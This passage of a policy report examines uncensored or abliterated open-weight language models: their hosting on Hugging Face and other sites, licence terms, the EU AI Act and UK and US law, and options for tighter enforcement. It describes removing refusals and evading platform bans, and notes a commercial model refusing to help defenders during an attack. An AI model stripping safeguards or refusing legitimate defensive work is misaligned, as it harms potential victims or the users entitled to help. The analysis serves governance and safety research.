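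Lin and colleagues considered this impractical at scale because installing a model takes at least ten minutes. Hugging Face now hosts more than three million models, so installing them all would take one machine about 57 years. But 1,000 machines could do it in three weeks, and testing could start with the models whose makers advertise them as uncensored. A university group couldn't afford this, but Nvidia, the chipmaker that agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion, could.

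Nvidia has promised that developers will still be able to upload and download models. It sells chips that people use to run models, which gives it a reason to keep the site open, but it also has more to lose from a scandal than a smaller company would. According to Qazinform, the cybersecurity publication Hive Security stressed that no evidence linked Nvidia to the removal of the modified GLM-5.3.

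Enforcement is also weak where the policy is explicit. Hugging Face prohibits sexual images of people who haven't consented to them. AI Forensics, a European non-profit, tested nine popular image-editing tools in Spaces, the part of the site where users run models online, and seven undressed the woman in a test picture. In a second test, also described in Engadget's *Hugging Face reportedly plagued with AI models generating adult deepfakes*, the group published a tool that recorded requests but made no images, and it received 1,081 requests in a week. About 73% were sexual, and 6.7% of those, roughly 53, targeted a minor. Only 3% of the tools the group audited had any check on their output. Hugging Face runs these tools on its own service, so it could control them much more easily than models that people download.

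### Other sites

GitHub hosts Heretic and many of the applications built on uncensored models. Its acceptable use policies ban content that directly supports unlawful attacks, but expressly allow research on vulnerabilities and malware, including tools that both attackers and defenders could use. A program that removes refusals, such as Heretic, fits this exception fairly well, but a program advertised as a malware generator does not. GitHub would still have to decide whether the malware generator supports actual attacks.

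Ollama's registry offered Dolphin models by default during the period 10a Labs studied, and a user could install one with a single command. Ollama evidently did not exclude models for failing to refuse requests.

When one site tightens its rules, users can move the models to another. Civitai, a site for sharing image models, banned models of real people in May 2025 only under pressure from payment processors. Its users organised to save the models and uploaded them to Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. The processors had no similar power over free downloads elsewhere.

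Some sites routinely copy models from Hugging Face. Lin and colleagues searched other sites for the uncensored models they had identified and found 2,473 on OpenCSG and 1,670 on ModelScope, both Chinese platforms, but only 83 on Kaggle and one on WiseModel. They reported their findings to Hugging Face and the other sites. OpenCSG and WiseModel promised improvements, and OpenCSG's promise matters much more because it hosts far more of the models. A site outside the reach of Western regulators may still cooperate if someone gives it a list of the uncensored models it hosts.

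### Licences

A licence sets the conditions for using, changing and sharing a model. Many developers add an acceptable use policy, which Stanford CRFM's *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) defines as a developer's policy on how a model can or cannot be used. These policies typically list the content and areas of use they prohibit.

Meta's Llama licence includes such a policy, which since Llama 3.2 (September 2024) has forbidden users to intentionally circumvent or remove usage restrictions or other safety measures. Abliterating Llama 3.2 or a later model therefore almost certainly breaches the licence, even if nobody uses the result for harm. The uncensored model Lexi derives from the older Llama 3, whose policy mainly lists forbidden uses, so Lexi's maker has a better defence. Meta could still argue that publishing a model without refusals helps others to break the rules.

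Only Meta can enforce its licence. It can terminate the licence, which obliges the licensee to delete the model, and it can sue or send a copyright takedown notice to the hosting site. In 2023 it sent such a notice to GitHub over a tool for downloading leaked copies of the first Llama. On Hugging Face, the person who uploaded the model can contest a notice, and the claimant then has 14 US business days to take legal action. Meta might lose, because courts have not settled whether copyright protects model weights, which a computer calculates.

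Meta also has little to gain from pursuing hobbyists. According to 10a Labs, versions of Llama make up about half of the modified models of Western origin, so Meta enforces this part of its licence rarely, if at all.

The Apache 2.0 licence, which Alibaba uses for many Qwen models, doesn't restrict how they are used. Anyone may modify such a model and publish the result, provided they include the licence, keep the required notices and mark the files they changed. Alibaba therefore can't object under the licence when someone removes a model's refusals. Because Qwen has become the leading source of new uncensored models, licences now offer less control than they did when most makers of uncensored models worked with Llama.

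An uncensored model's page may list the wrong licence. If the maker of a modified Llama model labels it Apache 2.0, Meta's conditions still apply, because the maker can't grant rights that belong to Meta.

The Llama 3 licence forbids using the model's output to improve large language models outside the Llama 3 family. Zhang and colleagues used answers from Lexi to train Mistral and Qwen models. Making a model forget something may not count as improving it, but Meta could argue that it does, because the purpose was to make these models safer. From Llama 3.1 onwards, Meta allows such training, but anyone who distributes the resulting model must give it a name that begins with "Llama". A generator licensed under Apache 2.0 avoids the problem.

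### When a modifier becomes a provider in the EU

The EU's AI Act places duties on the provider of a general-purpose AI model, usually the company that trained it. In July 2025, the European Commission issued guidelines on when someone who modifies a model also becomes a provider. As a rough test, the modification must use more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. If the modifier can't find out the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10^23 operations for most models and a third of 10^25 for those that pose a systemic risk.

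Makers of uncensored models come nowhere near this. The computing power for training is roughly six times the number of weights times the number of tokens. A model with eight billion weights and 15 trillion training tokens, about the size of Llama 3.1's smallest version, took

6 × (8 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 7.2 × 10^23 operations,

and a third of that is 2.4 × 10^23. Hartford's Dolphin project planned to use about 4.5 million examples. If each had 500 tokens, one pass through all of them with a model of this size would take about 1.1 × 10^20 operations, less than a two-thousandth of the limit. Abliteration doesn't retrain the model and needs far less.

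The computing-power test makes sense for the duties it triggers, which mostly involve documentation, copyright and a summary of the training data, because a small modification adds little to document. But it is a poor measure of how much a modification changes a model's safety, since abliteration can remove nearly all refusals with very little computing power. Lowering the limit would not help much. Under the ordinary duties, a hobbyist who became a provider would have to describe the modification but would not have to make the model refuse anything. The duty to assess and reduce systemic risk applies only to models classed as having that risk, and it falls on the original developer unless the modification is very large.

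### Laws on particular material and conduct

The EU has also amended the AI Act to ban AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material from 2 December 2026, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). These bans matter most for image tools such as those AI Forensics tested, and are less likely to affect an uncensored model that writes only text.

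The United Kingdom's Crime and Policing Bill, introduced in February 2025, also targeted the tools. It set out an offence of making, adapting, possessing or supplying an AI tool designed to generate child sexual abuse images, with a maximum sentence of five years. The offence depends on what the tool is made or adapted for. Training an image model on such material adapts it for this purpose, but removing a chat model's refusals in general does not obviously do so.

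An older British law, section 58 of the Terrorism Act 2000, is more relevant to forget sets. It makes it an offence to collect or record information likely to be useful to a terrorist, or to possess a document containing it, even without any terrorist intention. Accurate bomb-making instructions could qualify whether a person or a model wrote them, so a British team that generates harmful reference responses on explosives may need a legal defence just for storing them.

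The United States has no comparable federal rule on possession of instructions. It is a federal crime to distribute instructions for making explosives with the intent that someone use them in a violent crime, so the same text can be legal or illegal depending on why a person shares it. The Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish intimate images of a person without their consent, including AI-generated ones, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. The act does not cover the models that generate such images.

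In late April 2026, the counterterrorism consortium NCITE demonstrated abliterated models to members of the House of Representatives. Andy Ogles, a Republican from Tennessee, said afterwards that such software was readily available on "kind of the black market". NPR pointed out that Hugging Face and GitHub are not black markets. Lawmakers who think they are dealing with illicit traders may look to the police, but these two companies are best placed to act because they distribute the models and tools openly.

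### Rules for the original developers

California's frontier AI law, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, apply to developers of the most advanced models, so neither covers a typical maker of uncensored models. California's threshold is 10^26 training operations, more than a hundred times the number used for the eight-billion-weight model above. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required developers of very large models to guard against unsafe modifications by others, but the governor vetoed it in 2024. Opponents feared that no developer could guarantee this for a model with public weights.

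China may restrict the supply of Chinese models abroad. In October 2026, its Ministry of Commerce proposed a ban on exporting AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure or government networks, and possible limits on the overseas use of "world-leading" language models. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Chinese developers have already become more cautious. Tencent and Moonshot reduced the offensive abilities of recent models, and Alibaba released its latest flagship Qwen without its weights.

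Hobbyists can only modify models that a developer has published, so withholding the weights would reduce the supply of uncensored models more than any rule for hobbyists. It would also deprive everyone else of the model. A less drastic option is to reduce the model's offensive abilities. If this works, the reduction should survive abliteration, as unlearning is meant to. But a developer may describe a model as less capable of attacks when it has only learned to refuse, and an uncensored version would then recover the ability.

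### Whether research is exempt

The AI Act exempts models developed and put into service solely for scientific research. A target model that is kept in the laboratory should qualify. The exemption doesn't cover an uncensored model that a hobbyist published for general use, but this makes little difference to researchers who download one, because the Act places the duties on its provider.

In Britain, academic research counts as a reasonable excuse under section 58 of the Terrorism Act. A company's safety team can rely on this less easily and might have to persuade a court that its work was also reasonable. In November 2025, the government proposed letting authorised organisations test whether models can produce child sexual abuse images. An ordinary research group has no such permission and should avoid the subject.

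| Rule | What it applies to | Who can enforce it | Allowance for research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face's content policy | Models and data on its site | Hugging Face | At the company's discretion |
| GitHub's acceptable use policies | Code and other files on its site | GitHub | Security research on malware and vulnerabilities |
| Licence for Llama 3.2 and later | Modification and use of the model | Meta | None for removing safety measures |
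| Apache 2.0 | Copying and modification | The holder of the rights | Not needed |
| EU AI Act, duties of providers | General-purpose models | European Commission | Models solely for scientific research |
| UK offence on image tools | Models made or adapted for child sexual abuse images | Police and prosecutors | Testing by authorised organisations |
| UK Terrorism Act, section 58 | Recorded information, including a model's output | Police and prosecutors | Academic research as a reasonable excuse |
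| US federal law on explosives | Sharing instructions with criminal intent | Federal prosecutors | Not needed without that intent |
| US Take It Down Act | Published intimate images | Federal prosecutors and the Federal Trade Commission | Good-faith disclosure for a scientific purpose |

A legal exemption doesn't override a contract. A British university with a good defence under the Terrorism Act can still breach Meta's licence, and Hugging Face can still remove the university's forget set.

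### Arguments over tighter control

The best practical argument for stricter enforcement is that a few accounts publish a large share of the models. Three accounts made over half the repackaged copies that 10a Labs found, and ten accounts published 45% of all the model repositories in its study. 10a Labs calls repackaging the narrowest point in the supply chain. Hugging Face could act on repackaging without a new law, since its policy already allows it to suspend accounts.

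Suspending whole accounts would also remove ordinary models. The third-largest repackager made 364 copies of uncensored models but has converted more than 26,000 models in total, so over 98% of the models removed with its account would be unrelated. 10a Labs estimates that uncensored models make up 80% of the largest account's output, which would make suspending that account easier to justify. But the same table lists 6% for the third-largest account, while the counts above work out to 1.4%, so these percentages need checking before anyone acts on them.

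Removing individual copies avoids this problem if the site can identify them correctly. Deleting everything 10a Labs' search returned would have removed more than 5,000 irrelevant repositories, and deleting everything on Lin and colleagues' list would have removed some unmodified models. Human review before each removal would prevent many of these errors, and it would be manageable if the site started with the most downloaded models.

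New repackagers could also replace the old ones. The work requires little skill, and Lin and colleagues note that Hugging Face offers a conversion service. The company could refuse to convert models tagged "abliterated", but that would give makers a reason to drop the tag. Lin and colleagues also want companies that rent out computers or training services to vet their customers' data. This could catch someone who trains a model on harmful answers, but it would miss abliteration, which leaves no training data to inspect.

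Makers are preparing for stricter rules. Weidmann told NPR that he is working to keep Heretic available if platforms take down abliterated models. The archiving of Civitai's models suggests that announcing a ban in advance helps people get around it. Removal may still reduce use, since people who join an archiving effort want the models more than typical users do. If Ollama stopped listing uncensored models, determined criminals would look elsewhere, but many programmers might not bother.

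Security work is the strongest reason not to ban the models altogether. In July 2026, Hugging Face used an open-weight model, GLM 5.2, to defend against an attacker after a commercial model refused to help, according to SiliconANGLE's *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker* (2026). Refusals can therefore hinder defenders during an attack. The case is weaker evidence for uncensored models, because the report names GLM 5.2 itself, not a version without refusals. NPR also quotes Samuel Hunter of NCITE as saying that law enforcement might use a modified model to simulate possible terrorist attacks, although NCITE had warned Congress about the same kind of model.

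Police forces, security firms and unlearning researchers can identify themselves, so they don't need anonymous downloads. Hugging Face already lets repository owners require users to request access. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* suggests that hosting sites restrict models trained specifically for harmful purposes, and a site could apply the same restriction to models whose makers advertise the removal of refusals. A team that wanted to generate training responses with one of these models would have to explain its purpose and wait for an answer. Independent researchers would find this harder than universities, and someone would have to decide which security firms are genuine. The restriction also wouldn't affect copies that people have already saved.
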